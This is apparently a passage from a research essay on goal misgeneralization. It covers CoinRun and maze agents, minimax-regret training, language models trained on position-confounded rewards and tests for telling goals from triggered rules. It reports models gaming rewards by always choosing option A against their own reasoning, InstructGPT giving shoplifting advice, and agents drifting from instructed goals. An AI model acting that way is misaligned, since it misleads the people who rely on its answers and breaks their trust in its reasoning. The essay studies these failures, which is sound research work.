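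The proxy was harder to remove in the cheese mazes, where the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese region was quite large. One likely reason is that the mouse loses less by following its proxy. An agent that runs past a randomly placed coin gets nothing in that level, whereas a mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is two squares away loses only a few steps, provided it then takes the cheese. Agents may learn more from rare levels in which the proxy fails completely than from common levels in which it nearly works.

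People now cite the 2% result as evidence in a wider argument about AI risk, which critics call a counting argument. According to this argument, many different goals would lead a system to perform well in training, but almost all of them would lead to something unwanted elsewhere, so a trained system will almost certainly have an unwanted goal.

In an online exchange with Oliver Habryka, a fellow writer on AI risk, Zack Davis objected that counting possibilities is uninformative unless they are about equally probable, as lottery tickets are. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet one can be confident that the true figure is close to 0.6. Davis then cited CoinRun, where an astronomical number of strange policies would fit the few levels with displaced coins but not seek coins elsewhere. Training produced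 a coin-seeking policy instead, presumably because the strange policies are more complicated.

Habryka replied that one can count solutions and also weight them by how much neural networks favour them. He argued that on any reasonable estimate of those weights, the unwanted solutions still far outweigh the wanted ones. Davis answered that the same reasoning would wrongly predict failure for image classifiers, speech synthesis, and chatbots that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. Davis also said that none of this makes AI safe.

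The experiment supports Davis against an unweighted count. It is weaker evidence on the disputed point, because once 2% of the training levels have randomly placed coins, a test on such levels is no longer out of distribution. The agent has learned to handle a kind of level it saw in training, from far fewer examples than one might have feared. The test does not show whether the agent would pursue a coin of another colour or ignore a yellow gem.

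The results from the line-and-gem agents suggest that removing one ambiguity leaves the others in place. Their target was in a random place in every training maze, so position could not serve as a proxy, but some agents still followed colour and others shape when the two no longer occurred together. This partly supports Habryka's side, though the agents settled on a handful of sensible features rather than an astronomical variety of strange ones. How reassuring this is depends on whether people can list the features that matter in advance, which is easy for a coin and much harder for the aims people have for advanced AI.

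### Training on the worst levels

A designer who doesn't know the proxy can't simply add levels that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to find such levels automatically. It defines a true goal and a proxy goal as reward functions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, by an amount C, if some policy optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of later levels are distinguishing.

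Ordinary training optimizes for a high average return over the training levels, but in practice it only gets within some ε of the best average. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. When α ≤ ε, training can therefore produce such a policy. For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but can lose more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because the model leaves out the biases that determine which policy training finds.

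The alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the levels. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ).

The adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to minimize its worst-case regret, an objective called minimax regret. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is at most ε, its average regret is also at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment.

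The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires a reward that is correct in all of them. It also assumes a perfect or nearly perfect adversary. Weak adversaries were the main difficulty in the experiments.

The experiments used three gridworlds. In the first, cheese usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third is the keys-and-chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

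With ordinary training, the corner game needed a share of about 10% to prevent misgeneralization, as keys and chests did, while the dish game needed only about 1%. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues also had not tested any share between zero and 2%.

The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them repeatedly. PLR⊥ can store only levels it happens to sample, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, all versions avoided misgeneralization at a share of 1%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games, even at the smallest nonzero share.

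In practice nobody knows the best return, so the more realistic versions used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there, and the adversary underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best return. When the starting distribution had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could create them.

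The researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in a corner maze with fixed walls and a fixed starting square. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, or the adversary improved, the agent collected the cheese from more of the positions. The partly successful agents fit neither of the two reward functions in the formal setting, because an agent that pursued only the corner would ignore cheese off its route, and one that pursued only the cheese would collect it from every position.

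### Would the results hold for triggered rules?

The formal results don't require the agent to have a goal, even though they write the proxy as a reward function. Since rewards can depend on actions, a reward function can represent a fixed rule by giving a point for each move the rule prescribes, which makes following the rule optimal. The first theorem therefore applies equally to an agent that always takes the branch leading up or right and to an agent whose goal is to be in the corner, provided that the rule works perfectly in the non-distinguishing levels. The second theorem doesn't depend on the proxy, and it excludes any policy with high regret, regardless of how the policy produces its moves.

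Which levels expose the problem depends on the goal the agent has learned. A key behind a wall can trap an agent that goes to the nearest visible key, but not one that values picking up keys. An experimenter who considered only the second agent might never label such a level as distinguishing. A regret-maximising adversary doesn't use these labels, so it could still find the level if the level generator produces walled-off keys and the regret estimate is good.

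For the same reason, we could not tell from an agent's success at this training which kind of agent it was. A large enough collection of rules could have low regret in every 15-by-15 maze, and so could a network that plans a route to the cheese. In a 40-by-40 maze, the two might behave very differently, and the theorem would not cover either.

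## Do language models and larger agents show the same pattern?

In 2022, Shah and colleagues looked for goal misgeneralization beyond small games and described five cases, two of them in language models. They designed three to produce the failure and found the other two in existing systems. These cases show that the failure can occur in many kinds of system, but not how common it is.

### Five examples from 2022

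The first agent had to visit five coloured spheres in a simulated landscape with obstacles. The correct order changed from episode to episode, and the agent received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent and dropped out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the bot, and to remember the order once the bot had gone. In the test, an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere replaced the expert. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, although the agent's inputs included its past reward.

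The simplest explanation is that the agent learned by imitation to go where its partner goes. Following the partner never conflicted with getting reward during training. The network also had to predict the partner's relative position, which probably made the partner more prominent in its representations. A goal of being near the partner would produce the same path. To distinguish the two explanations, experimenters could remove the anti-expert partner halfway through. An agent repeating the demonstrated route would then continue in the wrong order alone, while an agent whose only goal was to be near the partner would have no reason to.

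The second agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with apples, monsters and shields. It gets a reward of +1 for each apple and -1 for each monster attack. A shield gives no reward, but it destroys the next monster that attacks. Shah and colleagues trained this agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed every monster, but it kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had included grids without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

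A rule of approaching shields explains most of this, and a similar rule could explain the surplus keys. But the agent did not put shields first every time, so the rule must at least compete with another rule for approaching apples. Because the agent can hold at most ten shields, an experiment could test whether it follows such a rule or values holding shields. Once it had ten, an agent that valued holding shields would gain nothing by approaching another, but seeing one would still trigger the rule. The agent would first need some practice with a full inventory, because it probably seldom had one within 25 steps.

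Greater variety in training also helped in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun. When they placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level, which it could not have done by following a rule tied to the end wall.

The third agent chops trees on a ten-by-ten grid, earns +1 for each, and never stops learning. When n of the ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

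0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11),

with a minimum of one in a million. Nine trees give a chance of about 29%, one tree gives about 9%, and an empty grid gives one in a million. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always paid. Once it became skilled, it cleared most of its grids and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero, the forest never recovered.

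A rule of chopping any tree within reach would explain the collapse. However, an agent that wanted as much wood as possible but knew nothing about regrowth would also clear the grid, so the agent may have lacked knowledge rather than had the wrong goal. The later restraint could be another rule, triggered by the number of trees. Researchers could train the agent to predict regrowth by watching trees at different densities, without letting it chop. An agent that planned for future wood could use this knowledge as soon as it could chop again, while an agent that followed a set of rules would change its behavior only after new rewards.

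Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, received no training for its task. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, received the reply "6", and answered 8.

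Shah and colleagues describe the model's goal as querying the user at least once before answering. A simpler explanation is that the model is imitating a routine, since a question follows the expression in all ten samples and language models tend to continue patterns. An experimenter could test between these explanations by starting the dialogue with an unrelated question from the model, which the user answers. That exchange would already satisfy a goal of asking at least once, but a model imitating the routine would still ask about the 6.

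The fifth case may be the result of a faulty reward rather than goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it learned to give informative answers because it had trained mostly on innocent questions. But the raters' instructions put helpfulness first, so some raters may have rewarded harmful advice.

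A habit of answering every question in detail and a goal of leaving people informed explain the reply equally well. Questions with a false premise could distinguish the two, because the habit would produce a detailed answer to the question as asked, while the goal would produce a correction.

Shah and colleagues also give a toy example in which they specify the form of the goal. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice. It multiplies a flight's cost, number of stops and night travel each by its own weight, adds the results, and books the flight with the highest total. It learns the weights from Alice's past bookings. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her bookings equally well. The first three rows below list the options in one of her past choices, and the last two list the options in a new choice between non-stop flights.

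| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice, booked | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice, cheap | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New choice, expensive | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Alice wants the cheap daytime flight, and the assistant books the expensive night one. It compares outcomes by construction and still misgeneralizes.

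### When the right answer is always A

Newer experiments train language models on a confounded reward, one that two different policies can earn equally well. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train ten small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 of these questions. In one version of the training the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. The reward was correct in both versions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

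After training on questions where the position of the correct answer varied, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After training on questions where the correct answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, which is about chance. With the same change in training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

The models had not simply forgotten their arithmetic. In one example, a model works out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which is option D, and then answers A. A second language model judged how often the written reasoning supported the correct answer while the chosen option was wrong:

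| Model | Varied positions | Always A | Always A, then retrained on varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave lower figures, such as 19% for the 3B model after always-A training. Both checks show a large increase for that model.

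The habit of choosing option A also spread to questions unrelated to mathematics. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The always-A version of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when it was option B. A model that preferred the harmful option would have kept choosing it after the order changed.

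This looks like either an action preference for the letter A or a rule of picking the first option. The swap doesn't show which, because it changed the letter and the position together. Listing the options in the order B, C, D, A would separate the two.

The model might instead have a goal over outcomes, such as having its answer marked correct, and believe that the answer key always lists A. It could then calculate the right number and still choose A. The career question makes this less likely because it has no correct answer, but the model may treat every multiple-choice question as a test. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling the model that A is never correct. A model with this goal and belief should then switch to another answer, while a model that chooses A out of simple habit should keep choosing it.

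The order of training may have helped the habit form. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter. In the second, they gave the letter before the reasoning, and in the third, they gave the reasoning first. So for the first two stages, a model's written reasoning could not affect its answer, while choosing A always earned the reward. Training models with the reasoning first from the start would show how much the order mattered.

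### Choosing between ready-made policies

A second experiment shows how training can favour one policy over another without teaching the model anything new. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a language model two policies, Alice and Bob. Every question was labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", but the questions themselves were the same. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse.

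The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 sample answers, half from each policy, until it began its answers as Alice or Bob about equally often. Then they used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

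Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Policy i has a probability wᵢ and an average training reward rᵢ, and the policies themselves never change. Each probability depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, through the usual softmax formula

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ).

Training moves each ηᵢ in the direction that increases the average reward r̄ = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ. Differentiating gives

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

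Suppose Alice and Bob each start with probability η = 0.5, and on A questions Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0, for an average of 0.3. Alice's η then rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice's η approaches 1, whatever she does on B questions.

The same formula covers policies that earn equal reward. If two policies tie for the best reward but one starts out twice as likely, its η rises twice as fast while any worse policy remains. Training that rewards a proxy and the intended objective equally can therefore widen the gap between them if the agent already follows the proxy slightly more often.

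The effect also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, and in a version where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. In another version, the questions had dates from 2024 to 2027. After training on the 2025 questions, the model did poorly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 questions did not help with the 2027 ones.

The researchers made Alice a context-dependent policy. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select such a policy and leave the unwanted half of its behavior intact, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates such policies. Mishra and colleagues' models come closer to showing that. Correcting a habit on one kind of question doesn't necessarily correct it on others. After retraining on varied answer positions, two of the Llama 3.2 3B runs still chose A on 76% and 72% of 50 general-knowledge questions.

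### Would a larger agent need a goal?

One could accept that the small agents follow rules and still expect larger ones to have goals. A network trained on one kind of maze can learn a response to nearly everything in it, but an agent that must win races in vehicles it has never seen needs a general method for working out what to do. That method has to be directed at some aim, and reward strengthens it only when pursuing that aim helps to win races. The more powerful the method becomes, the more reward the agent loses if the aim is wrong. Training should therefore push the agent towards one goal that it pursues in every context.

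A commenter on Peli Grietzer and Turner's maze statistics argued more simply that a big enough network might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, perhaps with a sudden jump in performance, because it would get more cheese that way.

The opposing argument is that larger agents could learn to represent outcomes and plan for them without having a single goal. Once an agent has worked out that it needs a faster boat to win a race, thinking about the race doesn't help it build the boat. It can use the same planning machinery for any subgoal, and different situations can supply different subgoals. Training would improve that machinery each time, but what the agent planned for would depend on the context. Evidence that larger agents plan would therefore support only part of the argument from scale, because it wouldn't show that they plan for a single goal.

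There is good evidence that the Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues plans internally. It formed plans in levels unlike its training levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared. Across 50 snapshots from its training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its internal plans were well developed. But hasty moves are especially risky in Sokoban, since one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

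The main evidence for the other half, a single goal across contexts, comes from language models' stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between two possible states of the world at a time, drawn from a set of about 500 descriptions. The larger the model, the better a single utility function fitted its choices. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

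In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested such preferences more strictly. They took 100 of these descriptions and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

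| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single small dip counts as a failure, so the scores may understate the models' coherence. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, and reasoning made a bigger difference than size, which is some evidence that models compare outcomes better when they can write the comparison out.

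A model's choices may also be coherent but not guide its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a utility function to the choices of seven recent models. The function predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the offer. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

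An explicit request for more effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They may not have believed in the sponsor. But if the rankings were goals over world states, they should have affected the writing, whereas they seem to affect little beyond questionnaire answers.

In one contrary result, the models' entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time when winning would fund something generally harmful. The models may have been working against that outcome, or the words describing the harm may have triggered a trained reluctance. To tell these apart, researchers could use the same words in a prompt where winning would prevent the harm. Quality should still drop if the words trigger reluctance, but not if the models have a goal of avoiding the harm.

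In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models' mistakes are consistent. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. They tested the Qwen3 family and three models that have since been superseded, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance in their errors. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic errors on hard ones.

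Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

These results count against the idea that scale by itself makes a model consistently pursue one wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about the form of what a model has learned, because consistency is compatible with every form. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin in level after level, so its error would be mostly bias, even if it only prefers moving right. A capable planner might have high variance because small errors accumulate over a long task. The tasks also had known correct answers and, as far as Hägele and colleagues could tell, no serious flaw in the reward, so there was little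 to make the models learn a wrong goal.

Agents with an explicit goal in their instructions provide a different kind of evidence. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether language-model agents drift from such goals and found some drift in every agent. This seemed to happen partly because the agents became more likely to continue patterns as the record of their earlier actions got longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer agents told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. They kept to this goal well under direct pressure. But when the record they received showed a weaker agent drifting away from it, they often drifted too and did not recover.

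This resembles Gopher's needless questions and the agent that followed the anti-expert, although the newer agents are far more capable. It is not conclusive evidence of imitation, because an agent trying to do what its employer wants might take the record as a sign that those wishes had changed. The experimenters could test this by telling the agent that the earlier trades were another agent's mistakes. A misreading of its instructions would be the better explanation if the agent then went back to maximising profits, and imitation would be if it kept drifting.

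## Can a behavioural test tell a goal from a set of triggered rules?

In most of the experiments so far, someone has to judge whether a goal or a rule describes the behaviour better. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization replaces this judgement with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The calculation uses only the path that a system takes, and compares two kinds of description. A "device" maps inputs to outputs, for example by turning whenever there is a wall ahead. An "agent" optimises some function, such as getting to a particular square. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

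### The calculation

Call the path τ. The observer needs a list of possible reward functions R and a list of possible devices d, with a prior weight η for each entry. Adding up over each list gives two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would take the path τ. The system need not be perfect. On each step it makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and slips otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Devices can slip too. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths. If the observer starts out thinking agents and devices equally likely, then

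P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20-by-20 gridworld. They give each mixture as a negative logarithm, so a lower number means a better fit. For goal misgeneralization, the numbers are 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices:

P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(14.1 − 30)) = 1 / (1 + 0.00000012) ≈ 0.9999999.

For a capability failure, they are 72 for agents and 69 for devices:

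P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)) = 1 / (1 + 20.1) ≈ 0.047.

The published figure for the capability failure is 0.0674, and rounding in the two logarithms could explain the difference. With either figure, only the misgeneralizing path counts as goal-directed.

### What the calculation does not establish

Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths themselves, so none came from a trained network. For the misgeneralizing paths, they picked the shortest route from a random square to the place where the goal used to be, because their maze agents had behaved like that. For the capability failure, they used random moves for 50 steps, unless the path crossed a memorised route, in which case it followed that route. The result confirms that the formula classifies shortest routes as goal-directed. It doesn't show how the real maze agents would score, and it leaves out the hard case, in which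 a large set of rules produces sensible routes.

Each device also saw only the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), whereas the agents in the calculation knew their position and the trained maze network sees the whole maze. The comparison therefore excluded most of the rules that a trained network could have learned.

A device whose input includes its position could change the verdict, as a small example shows. A system walks ten squares right along a corridor, then turns up a side passage and walks ten squares to its end, although the corridor continues ahead. Suppose there are 200 equally weighted possible goal squares and only one best move at each step. Averaged over all slip rates, the probability of 20 best moves in a row is 1/21, so the goal at the end of the passage contributes 1/(200 × 21) = 1/4,200 to p_agt.

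A device that senses only the cell in front of it can't turn reliably at the right square, because the cell ahead is empty there, as it was on the earlier squares. A device that senses its position can. How much this affects the verdict depends on the prior. If every possible table of moves has the same weight, the devices have a one-in-four chance of getting the move right at each new square, so they do badly. But if the observer gives a weight of 1/50 to the short rule "go right for ten squares, then up", that rule contributes 1/(50 × 21) = 1/1,050 to p_dev, four times as much as the goal contributes to p_agt.

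| What the devices see | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell in front and their last move | 8.3 | 14.7 | 0.998 |
| Their position, all tables of moves equally likely | 8.3 | 27.7 | Above 0.9999 |
| Their position, weight of 1/50 on the short rule | 8.3 | 7.0 | 0.20 |

The goal and the short rule fit the path equally well, so the last conclusion depends entirely on the prior weights. Paths from other starting squares would help distinguish the two, because the same goal would predict all of those paths, while the short rule would send a system that started elsewhere into a wall.

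Langosco and colleagues' list of goals was narrow too. Every candidate was a single square, so the list left out goals such as being as far right as possible, or valuing both the cheese and the corner. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, a system heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. If the list contains only fixed goals, the agent score is 92.1 and the device score is 64.5, and the system is classified as a device because the device score is lower. Adding agents that occasionally switch goals lowers the agent score to 30.3, which reverses the verdict. Langosco and colleagues did not include switching, so their test might classify an agent with context-dependent goals as a device.

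Even correctly classifying a system as an "agent" would not rule out triggered rules. Orseau and colleagues point out that it can be natural to describe a purely reactive system in terms of goals. Their example is the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without searching through future moves. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. The calculation finds the description that best predicts behaviour, but it does not show how the network produces its moves.

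*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related score, which measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's moves than random guessing does. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. But any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. The paper avoids this by scoring only goals about things other than the actions, such as states of the maze. For CoinRun, that restriction would assume the answer, since the dispute is whether the agent favours a place or the action "right".

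### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the answer is never unique. One of them, representational unidentifiability, comes mostly from the choice of scale. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four squares behaves exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. It also includes the trivial case of a constant reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

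Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It arises when two rewards make the observed behaviour optimal but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as with the coin and the end wall in CoinRun's training levels. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It might also place a smaller value on a square y that lies on one of those routes. Moving the walls reveals that it does value y, and moving them again shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

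Amin and Singh also ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. The best reward estimate they could get from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. They prove that if an experimenter can rearrange the environment freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. A few well-chosen mazes can therefore reveal more than thousands of runs in similar ones.

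The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that its rewards depend on its location. The method identifies which goal an agent has, once we know that it has one, but it could also detect an agent without one. An agent that always approaches the nearest visible key might behave so inconsistently across mazes that only a constant reward fits its behaviour. That would show that the agent isn't optimally pursuing any goal about locations.

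Someone could reply that the agent has a goal and plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this reply can be made about any behaviour. They treat a policy as the output of a planner applied to a reward, and for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A reward can also represent any policy by giving a point for each move the policy prescribes, if the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This "goal" of doing whatever the policy does fits the CoinRun agent, a thermostat and a table of random moves equally well. Watching the system in more environments need not help. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann find that such degenerate planner-reward pairs are among the simplest.

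A reward can depend on whole histories as well as on actions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks the exact history it produces above every other. Goals also have no natural level of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. Each new test can separate two of these goals, but someone can always add another condition to a goal.

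An agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs, so it can be hard to predict even if the agent's goal is known and it never makes a mistake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Its patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything observed so far but lead to opposite choices of treatment. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the advantage the AI sees in one treatment could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Its choice is easier to predict if the new blood pressure was common in training. An agent can therefore make an unexpected choice in a test because the situation is unfamiliar, even if it has the expected goal, so it is better to change things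 that the agent has often seen vary.

Because a goal and a set of rules can produce the same behaviour, a behavioural test can only compare a particular goal, pursued with a known level of skill, with a particular set of rules. The experimenter also has to write down in advance what behaviour to expect from each.

### Tests that can still discriminate

The table gives the predictions for four tests.

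| Change | Goal of reaching an outcome | Rules triggered by cues |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route but leave another open | Takes the other route, even if it starts in an unusual direction | Stalls, unless a learned rule happens to cover the detour |
| Move the cue but not the outcome | Goes to the outcome, if it can detect it without the cue | Follows the cue |
| Put a proxy some way off the route to the main target | Makes the detour only if the proxy is worth the delay | Makes the detour whenever the cue is strong enough |
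| Make the outcome worthless | Stops pursuing it at once | Continues until further training changes the rules |

Blocking the mouse's usual route is hard to do in the cheese mazes because they have no loops, so a blocked corridor would leave the mouse with no other way to the cheese. An experimenter would need mazes with loops, which the mouse never saw in training, and would first have to check that it can navigate them when nothing is blocked. No one appears to have published this test on the maze agent. The permeable wall in CoinRun opened a route instead of closing one.

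Arghal and colleagues ran related tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model instructed to reach a goal square. They mirrored and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance, which is evidence against a habit of moving in one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. A rule of fetching a key whenever a door is in sight would produce the same result, so this test does not show that the model was planning.

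If a test moves the cue but not the outcome, the agent needs some way to find out that the outcome has not moved. An experimenter could give a maze agent a memory, train it, and then add a dummy piece of cheese that does not end the episode. An agent with the goal of ending the episode should leave the dummy after one visit and try the other piece. An agent that steps towards anything yellow should stay or keep coming back, but an agent whose goal was to be next to something yellow would stay too. In Mini and colleagues' edits, the mouse often followed a false location for the cheese, but without a memory it could not have learned that the location was false.

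In 2022, Alex Turner's team proposed testing an agent out of distribution with several proxies, placed so that approaching one takes the agent away from another. By moving some proxies closer, the experimenter could change which one the agent goes out of its way to reach. The team reasoned that an agent must care at least somewhat about any proxy it goes out of its way for.

That inference is too quick, because a rule of approaching keys would also take the agent on detours. The experimenter can learn more by varying the price. Suppose an agent values the main target at 10 and a proxy at 2, and discounts both by 0.9 per step. The target is t steps away, and the proxy is d steps down a side corridor, so fetching it delays the target by 2d steps. The detour is worth making when

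0.9^d × 2 > 0.9^t × 10 × (1 − 0.9^(2d)).

If the target is 10 steps away, the agent should go up to 2 steps down the side corridor for the proxy. If the target is 20 steps away, it should go up to 7, because a delay takes less value away from a distant target. A rule triggered only by the sight of the proxy gives no reason to expect this change. The experimenter could keep the side corridor the same, lengthen the route to the target, and see whether the agent becomes more likely to turn off. A more complicated set of rules could imitate the change, but it would have to respond correctly to the distances to both the proxy and the target.

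Arghal and colleagues ran the closest experiment on a trained network. They removed the door from their grids but left the key, which was now useless. The language model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In other grids, where two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

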